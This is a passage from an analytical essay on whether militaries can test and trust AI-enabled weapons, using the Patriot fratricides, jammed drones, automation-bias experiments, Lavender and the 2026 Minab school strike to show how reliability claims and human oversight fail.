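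Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody died.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before it could fire. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

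The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, from US Central Command, which ran the war. According to Central Command, two batteries and the headquarters all mistook the aircraft for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the headquarters ordered the launch. In both accounts, the system showed a missile where there was none. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, suggested in MIT Technology Review that nearby batteries had interfered with each other electronically. If so, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, and the operators were wrong to become more confident.

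The inquiries also reached different conclusions about blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any punishment.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, stopping eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile. The two mistaken shootings were rare relative to the number of flights, about one in 20,000, but they made up two of the eleven engagements Hawley counts. The board concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly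 suited to this war.

The armed forces already knew about some of the faults. The board noted that the identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army also took the Patriot to war with a fault that testing had found. *Machine Failing* cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had exposed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in training.

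After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Horowitz expects commanders to refuse weapons they cannot trust, as the Air Force did here. But this refusal came after two fatal errors, and it did little harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. Under a continuing missile attack, the Air Force would have had to choose between endangering its pilots and endangering troops on the ground.

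The Army later changed the Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Britain decided to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit would show every failure of its identification equipment. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the tests departed from the script.

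Other systems have had similar failures since. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. The Navy's investigation found a rapid series of missteps, along with a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

ARI thinks Congress should require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react immediately. Five seconds might stop a person from approving targets by reflex. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the extra time did not help because they had little information with which to challenge the computer. The rule would also exempt the cases in which speed creates the most pressure to automate.

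### When the radio link fails

A person's order can also fail to reach the weapon at all. In Ukraine, pilots fly small attack drones using video from an onboard camera, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link. Some Ukrainian units have tried replacing the radio with a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, which can't be jammed but can be cut. Another solution is last-stage autonomy, in which onboard software finishes the attack.

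This software can be useful without being very good. In another invented example, jamming cuts the link on 60% of flights, and a pilot hits the target on 70% of the flights where the link holds. Without autonomy, 28% of the drones hit. Software that hits only 30% of the time after the link is lost would add hits on another 18% of flights, for a total of 46%. A commander who demands reliability should therefore choose the drone with the software, even though the software fails in 70% of the attacks it has to finish.

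This reverses the usual effect of the demand for reliability. By Horowitz's standard, an autonomous weapon only has to match what it replaces, and a drone that has lost its pilot and has no software will almost certainly miss. He told Schneider that last-stage autonomy becomes "an absolute necessity" for forces that have to fight under heavy jamming. His standard is sensible, but under jamming it is very low, and the enemy can lower it further by jamming more. Ukrainian soldiers could reasonably accept a drone with last-stage autonomy before anyone had tested it thoroughly, although the only way to know how well a particular model works is from its combat record.

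The calculation leaves out what happens when the software is wrong, and the same software can make a weapon more reliable but less safe. A drone that loses its link and crashes in a field harms nobody, whereas one that locks on to the wrong vehicle may kill people its pilot never meant to attack.

The risk depends partly on how much the drone decides. A drone that only follows a tank its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon. But Horowitz says some weapons may carry a library of approved targets. If such a drone loses sight of the marked tank and picks another vehicle from its library, it has become autonomous, perhaps without its pilot knowing. Armed forces that adopt drones that only follow a marked target because of jamming will have a reason to adopt ones that can choose a new target, since tanks move and a drone that can choose again will hit more often.

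ARI considers lost communications the strongest case for removing people from the decision, and also the most dangerous, because nobody can call the weapon back. The Pentagon requires a weapon in difficulty to break off or ask for instructions, but this rule gives less protection when a jammed drone cannot ask. The safeguard then depends on limits the operator sets before launch.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

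The Pentagon has begun to plan for a war in which more decisions must be made faster than humans can make them. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces fire at. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it and described it in June.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future argues that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It predicts a move from the current practice, in which a person initiates each action, to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Patriot's two modes differ in a similar way.

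The passages that Bloomberg quotes give a tentative answer to a question close to Work's. They justify full autonomy by the enemy's speed and technology, and set no level of reliability that the machines must reach first. But the wording is conditional, and the doctrine does not replace the directive's tests and reviews.

The writers also warn against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". They say that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and they call for clear ethical guidelines but do not provide any. According to an appendix on the history of automation in targeting, automation cannot replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

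Some targeting experts hope that AI will also catch errors. For example, software could check each target against public sites such as Google Maps and prompt a person to look again if something seems wrong. Such a check takes little time, so in this case speed and care do not conflict.

Hawley's account of the Patriot suggests that the doctrine's writers expect too much from human monitoring. The general who asked for his help after the 2003 shootings described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. American air and missile defences had operated for about 20 years under a rule requiring "positive human control", but in his experience officials would say that a system met the rule even if there was little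 more than somebody sitting at the console.

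## Whether a military can tell that an AI weapon works

Officials who decide whether to field a weapon are not much better placed to judge it than Hawley's operators, who sat beside the machine. Reliability is a probability, which officials can't observe directly. They can observe only a number of launches and the result of each, so a commander can sincerely want a reliable weapon without knowing whether he has one.

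### How many trials a claim needs

Ten hits in ten launches show only that a new drone model hits at least 74% of the time, at the usual standard of 95% confidence. A model that hits three times in four would hit all ten in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. But a platoon that has seen ten hits in ten launches will probably trust the model.

The calculation behind that figure is short. If a weapon works with probability *R* on each trial, and no trial affects another, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. A weapon that works 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure, but a chance of just under 5% of getting through 59. If a weapon does get through 59, testers can claim a reliability of 95% with 95% confidence, because a worse weapon would get that far less than one time in twenty. For any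 confidence *C*, they need enough trials to bring *R*ⁿ down to 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

rounded up to a whole trial. If testers allow one failure, they need more trials to make the same claim.

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

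The more reliable a weapon is, the harder its reliability is to check. A morning of tests can reveal the problem with a drone that fails one time in four, but a drone that fails one time in a thousand may go through its whole development without a failure. As AI improves, anyone who wants to prove the improvement therefore needs longer tests.

A test that allows no failures also rejects good weapons. A drone that works 97% of the time has only a 17% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure, so its makers have good reason to ask for leniency. The test's 95% confidence means that a substandard weapon has at most a one in twenty chance of passing, so a service that tested a hundred substandard weapons might pass five of them.

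Showing that a weapon rarely causes accidents can take an impractical number of trials. Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. To show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the rate was lower than that, the Army would have had to watch nearly 60,000 friendly flights without an error, more than the coalition flew in that campaign.

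### When trials do not resemble combat

All these figures assume that each trial is a fresh, random sample of the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. Test ranges rarely provide that. A drone might work 99.9% of the time in clear air and 70% in fog. Testers who fly it 299 times over a desert in June will probably see no failures, and can claim 99% reliability. At a front with fog one day in five, the same drone would fail on about 6% of its flights.

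Testers also learn almost nothing from a hundredth pass over the same tank, because a classifier that sees it from the same angle in the same light will usually give the same answer. They learn more by varying the conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three of terrain and five enemy countermeasures make 60 combinations. Claiming 95% reliability in every one would take 59 trials of each, or 3,540 in total.

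Tuning an AI weapon to pass its trials can make it less reliable elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that was trained on images of many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. If its engineers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical scenes. The paper argues for regulation, but the brittleness it describes is well documented. Lushenko also ran the experiment on senior officers' trust in AI.

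Fog occurs by chance, but an enemy who discovers that a net over the turret fools the classifier will put nets on all his tanks. The commander then cares less about the weapon's average reliability than about its reliability in the worst conditions the enemy can arrange, which no random sample of trials measures.

Software updates are a third difficulty, because trials measure only the version tested. Strictly, testers have to start counting again after each update to a learned classifier. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Hegseth told the Pentagon in January to get the latest commercial models to its users within 30 days of public release. The order will probably affect advisory software more than drones. Still, showing 99% reliability for a new version every month would take ten flawless trials a day.

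If testers could look inside the program for evidence that it works, they would need fewer trials. Arms inspectors could get evidence about what was inside a nuclear missile. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI that reveals a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

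### Outside judgements from 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the JASON scientists doubted whether the usual methods of checking software would work on deep neural networks, and warned that this could become a roadblock to military use. Two years later RAND harshly criticized the Pentagon's own testing methods rather than the technology. In 2020 Michèle Flournoy and Avril Haines, both former senior officials, led a study that proposed practical steps to improve testing of machine-learning systems. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence then concluded that testing designed for older equipment was not sufficient and that the Pentagon needed "an entirely new type" of testing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, which cites all four, urged the department to adopt the later reports' recommendations.

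The Pentagon has since written some of the missing rules. In 2024 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued a manual for AI-enabled systems. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant who specialises in engineering, examined it for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium in April 2026. Under the manual, testers check the model, then its integration into the larger system, then its performance in operations. The government must use test data that the contractor did not use for training, because a classifier tested on its training pictures will look more accurate than it is.

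Testers are also beginning to write "assurance cases", which are structured arguments, backed by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a particular range of conditions. This is sounder than a single pass mark because testers must say where the evidence stops applying.

But Courtney found that the services have no common standard for the evidence. Each test authority decides for itself which statistical methods are valid, how many trials are enough, how much risk is acceptable and which hostile scenarios to try. By the arithmetic above, one service could call a system proven after 59 trials while another demanded 299, and both could say they had followed the manual. The services also don't accept each other's approvals. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force program that predicts engine faults to ship turbines, it would have to evaluate the program from the beginning.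 That wastes effort, although a new evaluation would be worthwhile for a classifier moving from the desert to the sea.

Courtney considers the handling of deliberate attacks the most urgent problem. An enemy may slip corrupted examples into the training data, or design an image that makes the program misread it. The manual includes checks of how a model performs on unfamiliar inputs, but no formal stage of model testing for such attacks. The gap is widest for advisory software, which Directive 3000.09 and its testing rules do not cover. Congress has ordered a common assessment framework for AI models, but it is due by June 2027, too late for projects already under way.

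Courtney worked from documents rather than test records, and gives his own view rather than the Navy's. Still, the criticism has changed since 2017, when JASON doubted that the methods existed. Courtney describes methods that exist on paper, but says the services have not agreed on what would count as passing.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz accepts that a weapon can perform better or worse than people believe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he divides the life of a new technology into three periods by the size and direction of that difference.

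In what Horowitz calls the automation bias period, people think the technology works better than it does. Armed forces are then most likely to field an unready system, and its users are least likely to catch its mistakes. Horowitz adds that the hype can be harmless if the product disappoints so plainly that nobody fields it.

A period of distrust, which he calls the "trust gap," often follows. The technology keeps improving, but people underrate it because they remember its early failures. This account predicts that armed forces will leave working systems unused, as the Union generals did with repeating rifles. Accidents can make this more likely, because they give officials who dislike the technology a reason to oppose all of it. An army that fields an untested drone and kills its own soldiers may therefore also delay the fielding of a good drone.

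In the calibration period, experience has brought beliefs about systems into line with their performance, and armed forces field them about as widely as their performance justifies. Horowitz thinks training can bring this period about sooner. He also allows that a little distrust may be useful even with a good system, if its job is to detect nuclear attacks.

Under the model, Horowitz's confidence in military caution and Scharre's fear of haste could both be right, at different times. But Horowitz says that the model is notional, and that some technologies skip the first two periods, as DVD players did by improving steadily without much hype. The model is also hard to use as a forecast, because an analyst would need to know how well the American armed forces' AI works to place them in a period, and the tests have trouble establishing that. Different people can also be in different periods.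 For example, a defence secretary may be overconfident about a system that his sergeants distrust.

Using a weapon corrects mistaken beliefs about it only if its failures are frequent and visible. A soldier finds out within days whether a rifle jams. The crew of an early-warning system may never see a real attack, so over decades of service they would learn about its false alarms but not about the missiles it would miss. If a classifier changes every month, last year's experience with it may be out of date.

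### Experiments on automated advice

Horowitz relies partly on an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick to show the dangers of overconfidence. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to give the details of the same study. It had 80 student volunteers in two groups, as did the published version according to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

In one experiment, students used a simple flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

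Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, though their gauges showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one student obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it. Horowitz's summary, that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, holds for the events that the aid got wrong. A commander who compared total scores would reasonably buy the aid, and would discover its weakness when an enemy found a way to produce more of the events that it missed. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They followed its errors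 anyway, so telling users the correct failure rate may not be enough to make them check.

Horowitz expects the person who activates a weapon to be careful because he will answer for what it does. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Automation Bias* with pilots of highly automated aircraft. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and those pilots may have been more careful people anyway. Many pilots also "remembered" seeing instrument readings that were not there. Armed forces that rely on users' reports to learn whether a machine worked should expect some of those reports to be wrong in the same way.

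Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge changes reliance on AI. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI program or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

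People least familiar with AI changed their answer after its advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz expects this pattern if a little knowledge makes people overconfident and more knowledge corrects this.

The experiment supports him less firmly than the curve suggests. On average, participants got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real experts.

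In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether soldiers behave differently from the public. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for age, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

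The cadets also rejected correct advice in about 44% of all trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of distrust, but the figure probably overstates how much the cadets distrusted the AI. Their 229 rejections would be nearly nine-tenths of the trials in which the AI was right, so the count seems to include cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public's answers. Horowitz can fairly take this as evidence that future officers care whether a system has been proven. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. They sensibly relied on the description, as an officer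 should rely on a test certificate. If a weapon's certificate is inaccurate, officers like them will trust the weapon more or less than they should.

Kahn and colleagues do not claim to know why the cadets did better, but it may have been their training, the three years between the two surveys, or their greater skill at the task. The experiment could not measure missed events, which were a large part of the errors in Skitka's simulator. Kahn and colleagues also warn that good individual judgement will not help if an army's procedures call for more trust in a program than its accuracy justifies.

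### How organisations misjudge risk

Schedule pressure can distort how the people who produce test certificates see a risk. Scharre's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, killing its crew of seven. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but because those shuttles had come home safely, NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable.

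*Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight of the shuttle programme. The 24 successful flights before it had reassured NASA, but by the formula above they showed with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12% per flight.

Schedule pressure can also change which failures testers count. After a failed trial, they must decide whether the weapon was at fault or whether a gust of wind, a flat battery or a clumsy operator spoiled the trial. Sometimes the excuse is true. But if testers need 59 trials without a failure and choose to discount one failure, a weapon that works exactly 95% of the time passes about 20% of the time instead of 5%. The report still shows 95% reliability with 95% confidence, even though nobody lied or skipped a trial. AI probably makes such excuses easier, because a failure without a visible cause is easy to call a fluke.

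This is the most serious challenge to the idea that commanders will refuse unreliable weapons, but Scharre's evidence for it is thin. The V-22 programme's manager seems to have known what he was giving up when he put the funding deadline first. NASA was not fielding a weapon, and neither case involved AI. There is also an old remedy, which is to let people with no stake in the schedule decide which trials count. The Pentagon's independent test office is partly responsible for this, but it is now about half its former size.

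### Adapting the tests

Defenders of military AI can reply that the formula describes a single large test before fielding, which is not the only way to test. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that armed forces could manage AI better than companies do, because they control how their people train and operate and have decades of experience with automated machines. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, for example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can. The Navy has good reason to trust the computer, since the launches are much alike, it has done a great many of them, and no enemy is interfering with the deck, but a drone that looks for tanks has none of these advantages.

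Simulation can supply enough trials. A computer can run 2,995 simulated attacks overnight, in fog or snow, at almost no cost, and Hegseth's January order made AI-enabled simulation one of its seven priority projects. But testers must then ask whether the simulator, rather than the range, resembles combat. They can check by predicting the conditions in which a weapon will fail and then flying it in those conditions. Simulation offers much weaker assurance when there are no real events to check it against. Horowitz makes this point about nuclear early warning, where a program would have to learn from simulated attacks, which he considers a source of risk.

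With staged release, a service first gives a weapon to a few units in easy conditions, then widens its use as results accumulate. Twenty units that each launch 15 drones produce 300 trials with ordinary soldiers, which is more than most test programmes could afford. The best American example is probably Task Force 59, which the Navy set up in the Middle East in 2021. It watched the sea using robot boats bought from commercial firms and software that flags unusual activity, and the sailors' experience reached the developers quickly. That is good evidence that staged release works for surveillance, where an error wastes a patrol or misses a smuggler. Learning from errors this way would be more dangerous with an armed boat.

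Courtney proposes stricter tests for more dangerous systems. An office chatbot could pass automated checks in 72 hours, and software that predicts repairs could move between services after a 15-day review. Targeting programs and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case that all the services accept. This would let testers focus on the systems that most need testing, provided that officials do not put a weapon in a lower-risk category to save time.

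Monitoring in use is the only one of these methods that can catch a new enemy tactic or a bad update after fielding. It works much better with pooled records, so somebody has to collect the reports from all units. For example, if jamming cuts a drone's reliability from 95% to 85%, a unit that launches 20 a month and raises the alarm whenever three or more fail will miss the change in about 40% of months. Before the jamming, it will raise a false alarm about one month in thirteen. Ten such units together launch 200 drones a month and can expect about 10 failures before the jamming and 30 after it, a difference that is hard to overlook.

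The 2024 manual requires programme managers to have a way to detect and respond to changes in performance after deployment. Some answers to GAO's survey suggest that practice lags behind this rule. Courtney notes that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered in January track new capabilities rather than older ones that are getting worse.

Monitoring also counts only the failures that somebody notices. A drone's crew can often see that it missed a tank, but if software recommends the wrong house, the bomb may land exactly where it was aimed. The military will then record the strike as a success unless someone finds out who was inside.

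## When the cost of failure falls on the commander and when it falls on others

Horowitz's argument depends on weapons hurting the people who use them when they fail. In their interview, Schneider suggested that an autonomous weapon can go wrong only within fairly narrow limits, such as by blowing up a school or returning to blow up its own base. The same fault could cause either accident, and each might kill the same number of people. Survivors at the base would demand a better weapon, and their commanders would probably listen, but a unit whose weapon hit a school might not even know what it had hit.

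### Who pays for a failure

Crews suffer at once when a weapon that should protect them does not work. They notice the failure and have strong reason to complain, so this case fits Horowitz's argument best.

Other failures kill friendly forces somewhere else. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were not harmed. But the headquarters that controlled the batteries also had aircraft to protect, so the losses affected someone who could act on them. One of the aircraft was British. An ally can't order changes to another country's weapon, but it can hold its own inquiry, as Britain did, and withhold its aircraft from later operations.

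Civilians in an enemy country have no such influence. Their deaths affect a commander only if lawyers, journalists, politicians or his own investigators find out and make him answer for them.

If a failure leads to a clash between two states, both may suffer. A robot patrol boat that fires on a foreign ship by mistake could start a fight that neither government wanted. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that it is hard to convince a rival that a software error really was an error. He suggests an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea.

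In the earlier example of two armies deciding whether to field a weapon early, *c* stood for the harm a failure would do to the army that fielded the weapon. When most of the harm falls on people outside that army, *c* is small, and fielding early is more often to the army's advantage.

The same fault can hurt both the commander and civilians, which supports Horowitz's case. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that military AI can mistakenly mark civilians as targets while overlooking real threats. A commander who wants to find the enemy therefore has his own reason to fix such errors. But engineers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose that a targeting program finds 80 of every 100 enemy vehicles and also marks 5 civilian ones. Its engineers lower the score required to mark a vehicle, and it now finds 90 enemy vehicles and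 marks 20 civilian ones. A commander who counts only enemy vehicles would call the program more reliable.

### Accidents among a force's own people

Armed forces do not always refuse dangerous equipment, even after deaths in their own ranks. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre counts more than 5,000 accidental deaths, or over 330 a year, most of them inside the United States. Accidents also caused 19% of American deaths in Iraq and 16% in Afghanistan. Scharre calls these rates business as usual and says senior officials pay attention mainly when several accidents happen close together.

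The total covers all kinds of accidents, including many that no weapons test would have prevented, so it does not show that commanders knowingly accepted faulty equipment. It does suggest that deaths lead to little change when they are spread out and people see them as part of the job. If a new vehicle killed two soldiers a year, on different training grounds, the military might never investigate its reliability.

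Even when its own soldiers die, a military may publish little about what it should improve. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, after neither radar nor any other defence had detected it. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that soldiers told the Associated Press that commanders had ignored warnings about how poorly the port was defended. The Army's review concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. The parts of the nearly 400 pages that the Army left readable recommend no discipline and contain little about what it should improve, although the blacked-out parts may contain lessons. The case has no known connection with AI, but it involved a failed defence and deaths on the side that relied on it.

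### Ten cheap drones

A commander can also make up for an unreliable weapon by using more of it. Suppose a cheap attack drone hits its target 30% of the time, and a unit sends ten of them at one enemy gun. The chance that all ten miss is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the unit has about a 97% chance of at least one hit. The commander can therefore depend on the group to destroy the gun, even though each drone will probably miss. On average, seven of the ten miss and come down somewhere else.

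If more testing raised the hit rate to 60%, the unit would need only four drones for the same 97% chance, and on average 1.6 would miss. At $500 a drone, the commander would save $3,000 for each gun. A testing programme that costs $3 million would therefore pay for itself after a thousand guns, and an army that expects a short war might sensibly skip it.

People who live near the guns have more to gain from the tests than the commander, whose calculation leaves out civilian injuries. If one stray drone in 50 injures a civilian, destroying a thousand guns would injure about 140 civilians with the untested drones and 32 with the tested ones.

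All this assumes that each drone fails for its own reasons, such as a weak motor or a gust of wind. But ten copies of one classifier will often make the same mistake. Suppose that the classifier hits bare guns 60% of the time and never recognises a gun under netting, and that half the enemy's guns have nets. Each drone still hits 30% of the time on average, but the chance of at least one hit from ten drones sent at the same gun falls to 50%, and sending ten more would hardly raise it. This commander needs better testing for his own purposes. With enough drones he might not notice random faults, but he would soon notice a shared weakness once the enemy had found it.

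### When civilians pay

Armed forces sometimes learn that they have killed civilians by mistake and do little about it. A New York Times examination of a hidden Pentagon archive on the American air war in the Middle East includes two examples. In November 2015, American forces struck a building in the Iraqi city of Ramadi after seeing a man drag a heavy object into an Islamic State position. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike. In early 2017, an American aircraft hit a supposed car bomb in Mosul and killed seven civilians, including a couple and their two children who were fleeing the fighting. Neither case led to a finding of wrongdoing. The officers involved may still have learned something, but they had little reason to fear the consequences of another mistake.

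Israel's military reportedly used an AI system called Lavender for targeting in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published a disputed account of it in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

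According to these officers, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand, found that about 90% were right, and then approved it for wide use. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that it belonged to a man. They also said the army used unguided bombs against junior militants to save its expensive ones.

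The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. No public inquiry has settled which account is right.

If the officers are right, Israel's army tested Lavender before fielding it, learned that it was wrong roughly one time in ten, and found that acceptable. American commanders sidelined the Patriot in Iraq in 2003 because of a somewhat higher share of mistakes, two in eleven engagements. They could do so at little risk, and eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable rate. But the Patriot's victims were friendly airmen, which is probably a large part of why American commanders tolerated its errors less than Israel's army tolerated Lavender's in Gaza.

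Some users do take harm to civilians into account. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Ukrainian drone companies keep a person in charge of the final strike because they think the risk of hitting the wrong target is too high. Ukraine is fighting mostly on its own land, so the civilians near its targets are often its own.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's investigation is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not released its findings.

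The missiles appear to have hit what their crews aimed at. According to the officials, the error was in the intelligence record. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes to the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Years later, staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System as a military facility, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

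Officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the data and there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Soon after the strike, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people. This is consistent with the later account, in which people left the record out of date and then assumed that a program would detect the error. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible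 and compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

AI at least made targeting faster. Staff once needed hours to draw up lists of proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to minutes, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House called every target of the first 38 days legitimate. If only 1% of those 13,000 or more targets were wrong, there were at least 130 mistakes.

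After the 2021 strike in Afghanistan, the Biden administration hired more specialists to prevent harm to civilians. Their work included mapping who lived near a target and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Nobody knows whether they would have recognised the school, but their job was to make commanders consider civilians before a strike.

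The consequences since then have been slow and mostly political. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress were considering rules to force its release. By early December, the families of the soldiers killed at Port Shuaiba had a redacted report, but no report on Minab was known to have been released.

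In response to the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some. Such a check might have saved the school, but Maven had become central to American targeting without one.

### Nuclear forces

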